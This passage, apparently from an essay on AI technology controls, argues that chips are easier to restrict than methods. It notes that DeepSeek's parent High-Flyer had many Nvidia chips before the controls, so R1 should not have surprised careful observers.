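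In her conversation with Economy, Zegart said that a government can control nuclear material, whereas the ability to build AI models is largely inside people's heads and will always spread. That is true of methods but less true of chips, because only a few companies make them and governments can restrict them, though the smuggling estimates show how imperfectly those restrictions work.

High-Flyer had bought 10,000 A100s before the first controls took effect, and it probably had several times that many chips by the time of R1. This contradicts the story of a poor laboratory that beat rich ones by cleverness. Libya had nuclear equipment it could not use, and Americans refused to recognize the Soviet Union's skills in 1945. DeepSeek had both equipment and skill, and an observer who had looked carefully at either would have been less surprised.
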